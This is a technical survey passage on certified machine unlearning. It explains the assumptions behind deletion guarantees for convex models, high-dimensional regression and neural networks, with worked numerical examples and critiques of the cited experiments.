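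The certificates also hold only if each earlier model is withdrawn when a new one replaces it and the requests are independent of one another. To test dependent requests, Benarroch and colleagues planted 16 copies of one mislabelled image as a single person's data and attacked the model after deletion. They measured leakage as the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that are equally hard to tell apart. When one request covered all 16 copies, the leakage was 0.15, below the certified limit of 0.30. When they split the deletion into eight requests and certified each separately, the leakage rose to 0.91.

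An operator can certify related requests jointly, but this requires more noise. In the extreme case where all requests are related and of equal size, the standard deviation of the noise in the model eventually rises by a factor of 1/(1 − c^K). With the κ of about 51 in the digit experiment, the factor is about 1.6 with 51 steps per request and about 11 with five.

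## What convexity, Lipschitzness and smoothness do in the proofs

The bounds so far depend on constants the operator has to supply: L, μ, β and, for the Newton method, M. Retraining gives ε = δ = 0 for any loss, so a wrong constant affects only the accuracy forecast. But the Newton method calculates its noise from L, μ and M, so an operator who underestimates L adds too little noise and the guarantee fails.

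| Method | Constants behind the guarantee | Further constants behind the accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | None | L, μ, β |
| Noise on the old parameters, with no update | L, μ | β |
| Newton step and noise | L, μ, M | β |
| Gradient descent and noise | μ, β | L |

Gradient descent doesn't need L because the operator can work out how many steps are enough without it. Allouah and colleagues note that if the loss is never negative, the squared distance to the minimiser is at most 2/μ times the current average loss. The operator can calculate a sufficient number of steps from this bound, μ and β.

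### A Lipschitz loss limits the pull of one record

In the stability bound, L is the largest gradient that a single record can contribute. A penalty that is the same for every record does not count towards L, because deleting records does not change it in the average loss, so only the part of the loss that depends on the data has to be Lipschitz. Logistic regression with a quadratic penalty and bounded inputs meets this condition without any limit on the parameters.

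Unconstrained least squares is not Lipschitz, because its gradient grows with the size of the error. Allouah and colleagues prove that one record can therefore move the minimiser any distance, even though the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Their example is the mean. Suppose nine people's answers average 0.5 and a tenth person types 5,000 by mistake. The mean is then 500.45, and deleting the tenth person's answer returns it to 0.5. If every gradient step halves the distance to 0.5, getting within 0.0024 takes 18 steps from the old mean but only 8 when retraining from zero.

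The guarantee still holds, because gradient descent ends near the same minimiser, but the time it takes has no upper limit. Adding noise without an update fails more badly, because no finite amount of noise can hide an unbounded shift. A Newton step would remove this record's influence exactly, because the squared loss has constant curvature.

Accuracy bounds also weaken without a finite L. Allouah and colleagues give a bound for sub-Gaussian gradients, whose large values are rare. Its penalty is of order m·ln(n)/n instead of (m/n)², or about 0.12 instead of 0.0001 in the worked example. Much of that increase comes from the proof, which accounts separately for each of the roughly n^m possible deletion sets. For example, deleting the highest 1% of values of a single normally distributed quantity with standard deviation 1 moves the mean by 0.027 and adds only 0.00036 to the risk.

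### Training that discards extreme gradients

Records like the 5,000 are out of distribution: they do not come from the population the model is supposed to describe. Allouah and colleagues define a separate risk for this case. The n − m retained points are a fair sample of the population, and an adversary adds up to m records of any kind, all of which the operator must later delete. Since the retained data are unbiased, there is no (m/n)² penalty, and retraining loses accuracy only because the sample is smaller. The added records instead slow unlearning, and Allouah and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used planted records to make certified unlearning slow enough to force retraining.

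Their remedy changes the training rather than the unlearning.

1. At each training step, the algorithm computes the gradient of every record.
2. For each parameter separately, it discards the m largest and the m smallest gradient values and averages the rest. This is a trimmed mean.
3. It takes a step of size 1/β along the trimmed mean.
4. When a deletion request arrives, it runs ordinary gradient descent on the retained data and adds noise, as before.

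With m = 1, training on the ten answers drops the 5,000 and the lowest answer. If the lowest is 0.1, the model settles at 0.55, and unlearning takes 5 steps instead of 18.

Let E be the average squared gradient length of the retained points at their own minimiser, which for the mean is their variance. The time to unlearn is then of order

nd · log(1 + (d/(aρ)) · (m/n) · E),

where a is the target for the excess empirical risk and ρ the strictness of the guarantee, as in the earlier method. Nothing in this expression depends on the deleted records. The operator does have to choose the amount of trimming, and so a limit on m, before training.

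The theorem covers deletion sets of up to a third of the data, or less if κ exceeds about 8, but its proof does not reach that far. It requires c(2κ − 1) to be at most ½, where

c = (6m/(n − 2m)) · (1 + m/(n − 2m))

bounds the error from trimming. At m = n/3, c is already 12. Solving the condition gives a limit of about 6.7% of the data for κ = 1 and 1.6% for κ = 3. The constants are also large. With 1% of the data to delete and E = μ = 1, the model in use before any request could have an excess empirical risk of 0.45 under the bound, although trimming barely changes the average of roughly symmetrical data.

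Allouah and colleagues tested the method on least-squares regression with 1,000 artificial records, adding 1,000 to the label of every record they would later delete. The deletion sets held one record, 10% of the data or 45%. Ordinary gradient descent needed up to ten times as many unlearning steps as the robust version, and each step took the same amount of computation. Results were similar for 16,512 records from a dataset of Californian house prices. Both versions slowed down as the deletion set grew, but the robust one slowed less. The theorem does not cover the 45% case, so the experiment is the only evidence for it. The privacy setting in the artificial test was very loose, equivalent to ε of about 31 at δ = 0.00001.

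### Strong convexity holds the minimiser in place

Bounding the gradient of each record's loss does not keep the minimiser stable under deletion if the loss has no curvature. Take the loss −wz, where w lies between −1 and 1 and every record z is either 1 or −1. It is convex and Lipschitz, but linear in w. With 50,000 positive records and 49,999 negative ones, the minimiser is w = 1. Deleting two positive records moves it to w = −1, the opposite end of the range.

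The average loss on the retained data differs by only 0.00002 between those two values, so the old parameter is almost as good as the new one. But an observer who sees w = 1 knows that the operator did not retrain. Hiding a shift of 2 with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 takes a standard deviation of 9.7, nearly five times the width of the range.

The usual fix is to add a quadratic term, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, which makes it λ-strongly convex. With λ = 0.01, the minimiser in the example is 0.001 before the deletions and −0.001 after them. The term also biases the solution, because it pulls the parameters towards zero whatever the data. If the best parameters have length B, this bias adds at most λB²/2 to the excess risk.

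A large λ increases the bias and a small one lets the minimiser move further. For the Newton method, this gives the bound of Sekhari and colleagues for convex losses, which Pandey and colleagues restate as

λB²/2 + mL²/(λn) + ML³m²·√(d log(1/δ))/(λ³n²ε),

apart from numerical factors. For fixed d and ε, the best λ is of order √(m/n), and so is the total. In the worked example with B = 1, the best λ is about 0.39 and the bound is 0.28, compared with 0.013 from the same 2021 analysis when the loss is already strongly convex with μ = 1. Replacing that analysis with the sharper 2026 one lowers the 0.28 only to about 0.17.

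Some of this loss is unavoidable, by the same argument as for the two biased coins. If one population of positive and negative records has an average of 0.005 and another has an average of −0.005, an adversary with 1,000 deletions can usually leave 49,500 records of each kind in both cases. Whatever w exact unlearning then returns, its excess risk averaged over the two populations is 0.005, which is half of m/n and fifty times (m/n)². By these arguments, the unavoidable excess risk for convex losses is between the orders m/n and √(m/n). Regehr and colleagues leave losses without strong convexity to future work.

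### Smoothness turns distance into risk

Strong convexity and the Lipschitz condition limit how far the parameters move, and smoothness limits how much that movement increases the risk. As in the analysis of retraining, if the population risk has zero gradient at its minimiser w*, parameters w have an excess risk of at most (β/2)‖w − w*‖², so a small distance from w* adds very little risk.

A kink in the population risk F removes this advantage. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 adds 0.00005 to the risk if F(w) = ½w², but about 0.008 if F(w) = |w| + ½w². The loss itself doesn't have to be smooth for this step, because averaging over varied data can remove kinks. For instance, the loss |w − z| has a kink at w = z, but its average over a continuous range of values of z has none.

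Gradient descent requires a stronger condition because it runs on the actual data. The slope of |w| is 1 or −1 however close w is to zero, so with a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. It never gets close enough to the minimiser for small noise to hide the remaining gap. Shrinking the steps solves this but slows convergence.

Regehr and colleagues restrict the parameters to a bounded region, and the lowest point could lie on its edge, so they have to assume that the population risk is flat at w*. Suppose the true mean is 0.5 but the model may only return values up to 0.4. The best permitted value is 0.4, where the risk still slopes. Moving to 0.39 adds 0.00105 to the risk, 21 times what the squared distance alone would give. A larger region avoids the edge but raises L for losses such as the squared error. Allouah and colleagues point out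 that on bounded regions L may grow with the number of parameters.

The Newton method needs one further condition, a limit M on how quickly the curvature changes. Suppose the average loss has curvature 2 to the right of zero and 1 to the left, and a deletion moves the minimiser from 0.01 to −0.02. The Newton step uses the curvature at the old minimiser, 2, for the whole step and stops at −0.01. This error is a third of the distance between the two minimisers, and it remains a third if all the distances shrink by the same factor. The squared hinge loss, which some classifiers use, has a similar jump in curvature. For such losses the error, and therefore the noise, may be of order m/n instead of (m/n)². Gradient descent is unaffected because it does not predict the new minimiser from the curvature at the old one.

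### As many parameters as records

In the worked example there are a thousand records for every parameter, and it is easy to set all the constants to 1. Pandey and colleagues show that this becomes impossible when d is comparable to n, even for ridge regression, which is least squares with a quadratic penalty. Each record has an input vector x and a label y, and its share of the loss is

f(w, z) = (y − xᵀw)² + (λ/n)‖w‖².

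The Hessian of this loss is 2xxᵀ + (2λ/n)I. One record carries information about a single direction, that of x, where the curvature is 2‖x‖² + 2λ/n. In the other d − 1 directions only the penalty contributes, and the curvature is 2λ/n. So

β = 2‖x‖² + 2λ/n and μ = 2λ/n.

To keep β constant as n grows, the input vectors must have a length of about 1. If d is comparable to n, the combined curvature from all the records then stays of constant order. λ must also stay of constant order, or the penalty would outweigh the data, so μ is of order 1/n. With n = d = 100,000 and λ = 1, μ is 0.00002 and κ is about 100,000. Rescaling the inputs does not lower κ, because it changes β and μ together.

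The earlier bounds then become useless. The limit on how far one deletion can move the minimiser no longer shrinks as n grows, and the Newton method's risk bound grows like n^1.5, to about 30 million for one deletion in this example. The squared loss is also not Lipschitz. Worst-case constants therefore cannot show that the method works, but this does not prove that it fails.

### One Newton step or two

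*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* and Pandey and colleagues replace the worst-case constants with assumptions about typical data. Both study generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, with a smooth, strongly convex penalty. They assume the inputs are random vectors of length about 1, and they allow the loss to grow as fast as a polynomial. As a result, the guarantee may fail for a small share φ of possible datasets. For a typical dataset, it covers every deletion set of up to m records, but a record like the mistyped 5,000 could make a dataset one that the guarantee doesn't cover.

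Both papers also replace excess risk with the average difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's loss on a new example. They do this because, with as many parameters as records, even a model retrained on all the data stays some way from the best possible model. An unlearning method succeeds if this difference in loss tends to zero as n and d grow together.

The papers differ in how many Newton steps they need. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* requires δ = 0 and hides the error with Laplace noise. If the error after the Newton steps is at most r, the noise vector b has a density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/r), so moving its centre by r changes the density by at most a factor of e^ε. The typical length of this vector is dr/ε, compared with only √d·r/ε for Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/ε in each coordinate. In either case, a prediction xᵀw changes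 by about the length of the noise divided by √d.

The table gives orders of magnitude for one deletion with n = d = 100,000 and a privacy parameter of 1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The predictions themselves are typically of order 1.

| Method | Error to hide, r | Length of the noise | Change in a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, Laplace noise | 0.0032 | 316 | 1 |
| Two steps, Laplace noise | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.0032 |
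| One step, Gaussian noise | 0.0032 | 1 | 0.0032 |

After one step, the Laplace noise swamps the predictions, and this does not improve as n and d grow. A second step cuts the error from order 1/√n to order 1/n, which is enough. The evidence against a single step is a calculation for this type of noise and simulations in which the error fell no faster than 1/√n. This does not prove that every one-step method must fail.

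Laplace noise has to be so long because a guarantee with δ = 0 must cover even events that almost never happen. The density ratio reaches e^ε only when the noise vector points exactly along the line between the two models. In 100,000 dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to that line, and the logarithm of the ratio is typically about 0.003 at ε = 1.

Pandey and colleagues use a different guarantee, Gaussian certifiability. It compares the observer's task with a standard one: given a single draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, decide whether the curve's mean is 0 or s. An algorithm is certified at level s if telling an unlearned model from the reference run is at least as hard as that. (They write ε for s.) At a false-positive rate p, the true-positive rate is then at most

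1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − s).

For Gaussian noise that hides a gap Δ, s is Δ/σ, regardless of the number of parameters. At s = 1, an observer who accepts 1% false positives detects at most 9.2% of unlearned models. The same noise meets an (ε, δ) guarantee with ε of about 4.4 at δ = 0.00001, but that pair alone implies only that the detection rate is below about 80%.

Under this definition, Pandey and colleagues prove that one Newton step with Gaussian noise is enough. They attribute the difference in the number of steps to the weakness of the older notion of certifiability. But one step would also be enough under the ordinary definition with a small positive δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the classical rule sets σ at 4.84r. This noise changes a prediction in the example by about 0.015, and the change still tends to zero as n grows. Moving from δ = 0 to δ > 0 removes the need for the second step, while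 Gaussian certifiability makes the accounting more precise.

The number of steps also affects what the operator has to store. The operator can compute the first step from a stored Hessian and the deleted records. The second step requires the gradient and curvature of the retained data at a new point, so the operator has to keep those data.

Both results allow few deletions. With Laplace noise, m must grow more slowly than n^(1/3), and the number of steps must exceed

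1 + log₂((1 + a)/(1 − 3a)), where a = ln(m + 1)/ln n.

For n = 100,000, this formula gives two steps for up to 4 deletions, three for up to 13 and seven for 40. With one Gaussian step, m must grow more slowly than n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. At this n, n^(1/3) is about 46 and n^(1/4) is about 18. The low-dimensional bounds, by comparison, allowed thousands of deletions.

Pandey and colleagues tested their theory on logistic regression with a quadratic penalty, with n = d between 500 and 5,000 and a privacy parameter of 0.75. After one Newton step, the error with Laplace noise stayed level as the models grew, while the error with Gaussian noise fell roughly as 1/√d. When they deleted m randomly chosen records, with m between 5 and 50, the Gaussian error grew roughly as m^1.4, more slowly than the m² in their bound. If that held for every deletion set, one step would be enough for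 m up to nearly n^0.36.

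## Guarantees for neural networks

Most of the proofs so far rely on there being a single best set of parameters for the retained data, which neural networks don't have. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their weights, leaves a network's predictions unchanged, so with a layer of 100 units, every solution has more than 10^157 equivalent copies.

A loss with one parameter is enough to show the problem. Suppose every record z is 1 or −1, their average is z̄, and the average loss is

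(w² − 1)²/4 − 0.1·z̄·w.

This curve has one valley near w = −1 and another near w = 1. With 50,000 positive records and 49,999 negative ones, gradient descent from w = 0 ends near 1. If two positive records are deleted, retraining from 0 ends near −1. But further descent from the old model stays near 1, because that model is already at the bottom of a valley.

Two runs can also drift apart when the loss is non-convex. Every gradient step brings them closer together on a smooth, strongly convex loss, but on a β-smooth non-convex loss, a step of size η can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + ηβ. With η = 0.01 and β = 1, a thousand steps can magnify a small difference about 21,000 times.

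### Noisy training, rewinding and Newton steps

When training adds noise at every step, the model's parameters keep fluctuating, but their probability distribution converges. In *Langevin Unlearning*, Chien and colleagues prove that the limiting distribution is unique for a given dataset, even when the loss is non-convex, provided the parameters stay inside a ball. As in their method for convex losses, continuing the noisy training on the retained data moves the parameters' distribution towards the one retraining would give.

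The guaranteed speed is the difficulty. It depends on how long the noise might take to carry a model from one valley to another, and the bound on this contains the factor

exp(4(R + ηL)²/(2ησ²)),

where R is the radius of the ball and 2ησ² the noise variance per step. With R = L = β = σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound can require about 10^92 steps to reduce the Rényi divergence of order 2 to 37% of its starting value. Chien and colleagues say that their non-convex bound is too loose to use in practice, and they test the method only on logistic regression.

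Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, start from an earlier point in training instead. The operator trains for T steps of ordinary gradient descent and saves the parameters from K steps before the end. When a deletion request arrives, the operator returns to this checkpoint, takes K steps on the retained data and adds noise. The checkpoint still depends on the deleted records, but less than the final model does. The noise level is

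σ = (2mL/(βn)) · h · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε,

where h = [(1 + ηβn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ηβ)^K.

The bracketed term bounds how far apart the original run and a run on the retained data can get before the checkpoint. The last factor bounds how much the remaining steps can widen that gap. Rewinding to the beginning is equivalent to retraining and makes h zero.

With the worked example's values (100,000 points, 1,000 deletions, ε = 1) and η = 0.01, rewinding halfway through a run of 100 steps gives σ of about 0.10. Rewinding halfway through a run of 1,000 steps gives σ of about 2,100, and even rewinding 990 steps gives about 190. The formula is useful only for short runs or very smooth losses. It also requires values for L and β, which Mu and Klabjan estimate by sampling for their networks. A sample can miss the largest value, and then the noise is too small for the guarantee to hold.

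In one experiment, ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained to classify photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, and then all the photographs of a few of them were deleted. Accuracy was measured by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Rewinding 74% of the training and adding noise lowered the test AUC from 0.984 to 0.953, while retraining without noise left it at 0.984. The noise level was fixed at 0.01 for this comparison, not calculated from a chosen ε.

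Mu and Klabjan also bound the excess population risk, which is rare for non-convex losses. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which

½‖∇F̂(w)‖² ≥ μ · (F̂(w) − lowest value of F̂)

on the retained data. This allows many minimisers but no poor local minima, and large networks satisfy it near their starting parameters. For full retraining with unlimited steps, the bound becomes 2L²/(μ(n − m)), with no penalty for biased deletions. But if 10,000 heads leave the 100,000 coin flips, the excess risk of the retrained mean is 0.0015, and this formula gives 0.00002. The bound can therefore hold only when the retained data are still a fair sample.

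*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the Newton step to non-convex losses and to models whose training stopped early. Where the loss curves downwards, an ordinary Newton step can move towards a maximum instead of a minimum. Regularisation prevents this by adding the same positive curvature in every direction. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the operator must know the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a unique optimal model, but a practical network has no unique optimum. Mu and Klabjan point out that the method's noise does not decrease as the dataset grows.

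### Clipping instead of assumptions about the loss

Koloskova and colleagues avoid all these constants by limiting what each step can do. Their method accepts a model from any training algorithm.

1. If the vector of trained parameters is longer than C₀, shrink it to length C₀.
2. For T steps, compute the gradient g on a batch of retained data, shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer, and update w to w − η(g + λw) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The term λw is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero.
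3. Train on the retained data in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise.

Step 3 uses only retained data, so it cannot weaken the guarantee.

For the proof, take λ = 0. After the first clipping, the unlearning run and the reference run are at most 2C₀ apart. Clipped gradients can add at most 2ηC₁ to this distance per step, whatever the shape of the loss. The noise therefore has to hide at most 2(C₀ + ηC₁T) in total. If each step hides an equal share, the Rényi divergence of order q is at most

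2q(C₀ + ηC₁T)²/(Tσ²).

Converting this to an (ε, δ) guarantee gives the noise formula

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)²/(ε²T).

Noise per step is lowest at T = C₀/(ηC₁), where σ² = 36ηC₀C₁ ln(1/δ)/ε². With C₀ = 10, C₁ = 1, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this means 1,000 steps with σ of about 6.4. Adding all the noise at once after the first clipping would require σ of about 97, whereas the noise from 1,000 steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 200. Any benefit from spreading out the noise therefore has to come from the gradient steps in between, which can recover some of the lost accuracy.

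Weight decay also shrinks the original model's parameters. The simplified formula for this version requires ηλ to be between ½ and 1, so ten steps shrink those parameters at least a thousandfold.

A second version clips the whole parameter vector instead of the gradient at every step. Each repetition then multiplies δ by a constant below 1 and leaves ε unchanged.

### Faster than retraining, but perhaps not because of the old model

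Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the data, with targets of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. They used a network of about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and one of about 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
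| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Gradient clipping takes 44% fewer epochs than retraining to reach a target accuracy of 40%, but only 23% fewer to reach 50%. These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10 because the network is tiny. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may be the better choice for operators with enough computing power.

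The noise also looks too small for ε = 1. In one gradient-clipping setting in the paper's appendix, the two runs can be 0.36 apart before a single noisy step, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. By Balle and Wang's exact condition, that gives ε of about 6.6 at δ = 0.00001, and reaching ε = 1 would take a standard deviation of about 1.34. The listed values match a Rényi bound of q at every order q, so the noise appears to have been set without converting that bound to (ε, δ). This does not affect the theorem.

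On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps, then overtook that of retraining after about one epoch of ordinary training. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that useful information from the old model survives, but their settings make this doubtful. In that run, C₀ was 20 and weight decay halved the parameters at every step. After eleven steps, the original parameters contributed a vector of length at most 0.01 and the clipped gradients one of at most 0.2, while the accumulated noise had a length of about 42.

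The result is similar for the baseline that adds noise only once, which does add enough noise for ε = 1. At the budgets nearest to its 12 epochs in the table, it shrank the old model to a length of at most 0.1 and added a noise vector of length about 137. It still reached 40% accuracy six epochs sooner than retraining.

The clipping proof gives a general reason to doubt that starting from the old model helps. As *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) points out, the proof holds for any two starting models, including a random one. If the procedure misses an accuracy target with probability p from the trained model, the probability from a random model is at most e^ε·p + 2δ. At ε = 1, a method that succeeds in 99% of runs from the old model would succeed in at least 97% from a random one. So if the procedure is faster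 than ordinary retraining, running it from a random model would also be a faster way to retrain. The noise may provide better starting weights than the usual ones. A fair test would give a random model the same clipping, noise and training.

Koloskova and colleagues also tried a larger network whose first layers had been trained on public data. They froze these layers and applied training and unlearning only to a small three-layer network on top. The guarantee covers the whole model, but only because the frozen layers were never trained on the deleted records. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, gradient clipping reached 60% accuracy in 32 epochs, compared with 34 epochs for retraining.

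Differentially private training stayed below 20% accuracy on the same task, even with ε = 50 and only 0.5% of the data to delete. Group privacy explains why the private model starts out poor, but not why it was still poor after 50 epochs of fine-tuning on the retained data, when a new model reaches 60% in 34 epochs. If that fine-tuning was ordinary training, the baseline was probably badly tuned.

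The clipping method has no bound on excess risk. Its proof limits how different two noisy models can be, but it does not establish how well they will perform after the ordinary training that follows.

### Noise in larger networks

At a given σ, the length of the noise vector grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. Dolgova and Stich used a network with 4.36 million parameters for handwritten digits, which would need a noise vector about 15 times longer than a network with 20,000 parameters at the same σ.

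They also applied gradient clipping to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover in 300 steps of fine-tuning. At their batch size of 64, that is less than half an epoch, so the result does not contradict the recovery that Koloskova and colleagues saw in longer runs. It suggests, though, that the operator has to repeat much of the training. Dolgova and Stich prove that, for fixed clipping lengths and step size, extra steps cannot reduce the required noise below a certain level. This limit applies to this type of proof, and a different analysis might show that less noise is enough.

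One way to limit the damage from noise is to split the parameter space into k perpendicular blocks and add noise to one block at a time. Each block's clipping lengths are smaller by a factor of √k, but each block gets only 1/k of the privacy budget. These effects cancel, so the noise's standard deviation σ stays the same, and every parameter still receives noise. However, each disturbance is shorter by a factor of √k, and the gradient steps can partly repair it before the next one.

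They also replace C₀, which allows for any starting model, with an estimate of how far apart models trained with and without the deleted data would end up. They get this estimate by training ten pairs of models that share random seeds and data order, and measuring the distance within each pair. This brings back the advantage of starting from the old model, but the guarantee now depends on the estimate. Even if all ten distances fall below the chosen limit, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, so ten pairs cannot support a δ of 0.00001.

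In a test that deleted one category of CIFAR-10, the block method reached 83.4% test accuracy in 0.85 minutes, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes. The 0.85 minutes cannot include the calibration, which needs twenty training runs, although an operator can reuse the estimate for similar deletions. Several uncertified methods were more accurate.

### Setting the guarantee record by record

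Worst-case noise is set high enough to cover the most influential record, but most records have far less influence. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* replaces the worst-case term in Chien and colleagues' analysis with a separate privacy loss for each record, calculated from the size of its gradients during training. The number of noisy steps needed to unlearn a record then grows with the logarithm of its privacy loss.

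The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The training images were ranked by privacy loss and used to form five deletion sets of 1,000 images. For each set, the model was fine-tuned on the remaining images. When the deleted images had higher privacy losses, the model took longer to come within 5% of a retrained model in accuracy and under a membership inference attack. This held even for ordinary training without added noise, which the theory does not cover. Privacy loss therefore helps predict how hard a set is to unlearn, but it does not provide an unlearning guarantee for these networks. The bound also contains a remainder that more unlearning steps cannot remove, because the original training stopped before its distribution had converged.

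Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, do turn such differences into a certificate. Suppose training takes T noiseless gradient steps and unlearning takes K noisy ones. For each record z, the operator keeps a running total of its influence,

N = c^K · [sum over training steps t of c^(T−1−t) · η‖∇f(w_t, z)‖],

where c is the factor by which a gradient step shrinks distances. The noise for deleting z is proportional to N. Storing the totals takes only one number per record. In their experiments, the noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold between records.

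This guarantee covers only one dataset and deletion request. The noise level also reveals something about the deleted record, and Benarroch and colleagues calculate that leakage separately. Their proof requires c to be at most 1, which holds for smooth convex losses. For a neural network, c could be as large as 1 + ηβ, and the total could then grow exponentially with the length of training, as in *Rewind-to-Delete*. They test the method on features from a frozen image network, so the part that unlearns is not a deep network.

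### Language models and other kinds of certificate

None of these experiments certifies a language model. ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny have millions of parameters, while large language models have billions. At a given σ, the noise vector for a billion parameters is about 220 times as long as the one for 20,000. Koloskova and colleagues list this dependence on dimension as a limitation of their method. Freezing most of the model would keep the noise small, but it does not help if the frozen layers were trained on the deleted text.

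Much of the unlearning work on language models aims to remove a topic, such as the Harry Potter books, instead of particular training records. Koloskova and colleagues note that these methods generally have no formal guarantees of data removal. Without a guarantee, small changes to a model's parameters can also undo the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by using such changes to try to recover a deleted category. Most of the unlearned models then behaved very differently from a retrained one, although unlearning by fine-tuning on the retained data did well. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such changes can recover, and show that it applies to any model that is statistically close to a retrained one.

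Some proofs for neural networks use ε and δ in guarantees other than indistinguishability. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study a single step that increases the loss on the deleted example. They prove that, for nearly perpendicular data points, the resulting parameters have almost the same direction as parameters approximately meeting the conditions that training on the retained data would satisfy, where ε and δ measure how nearly those conditions hold. They describe this property as necessary for unlearning, but it is not sufficient for indistinguishability, as Guo and colleagues' example with the non-zero weight showed.

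*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) certifies how often an image generator still produces a forbidden concept under attack. Here, ε is a margin of error and 1 − δ is a confidence level. Estimating one directly observed failure rate with a margin of 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 would take about 58,000 test images under the standard bound used in the proof. A generator could pass such a test even if its parameters still depended heavily on the deleted images.
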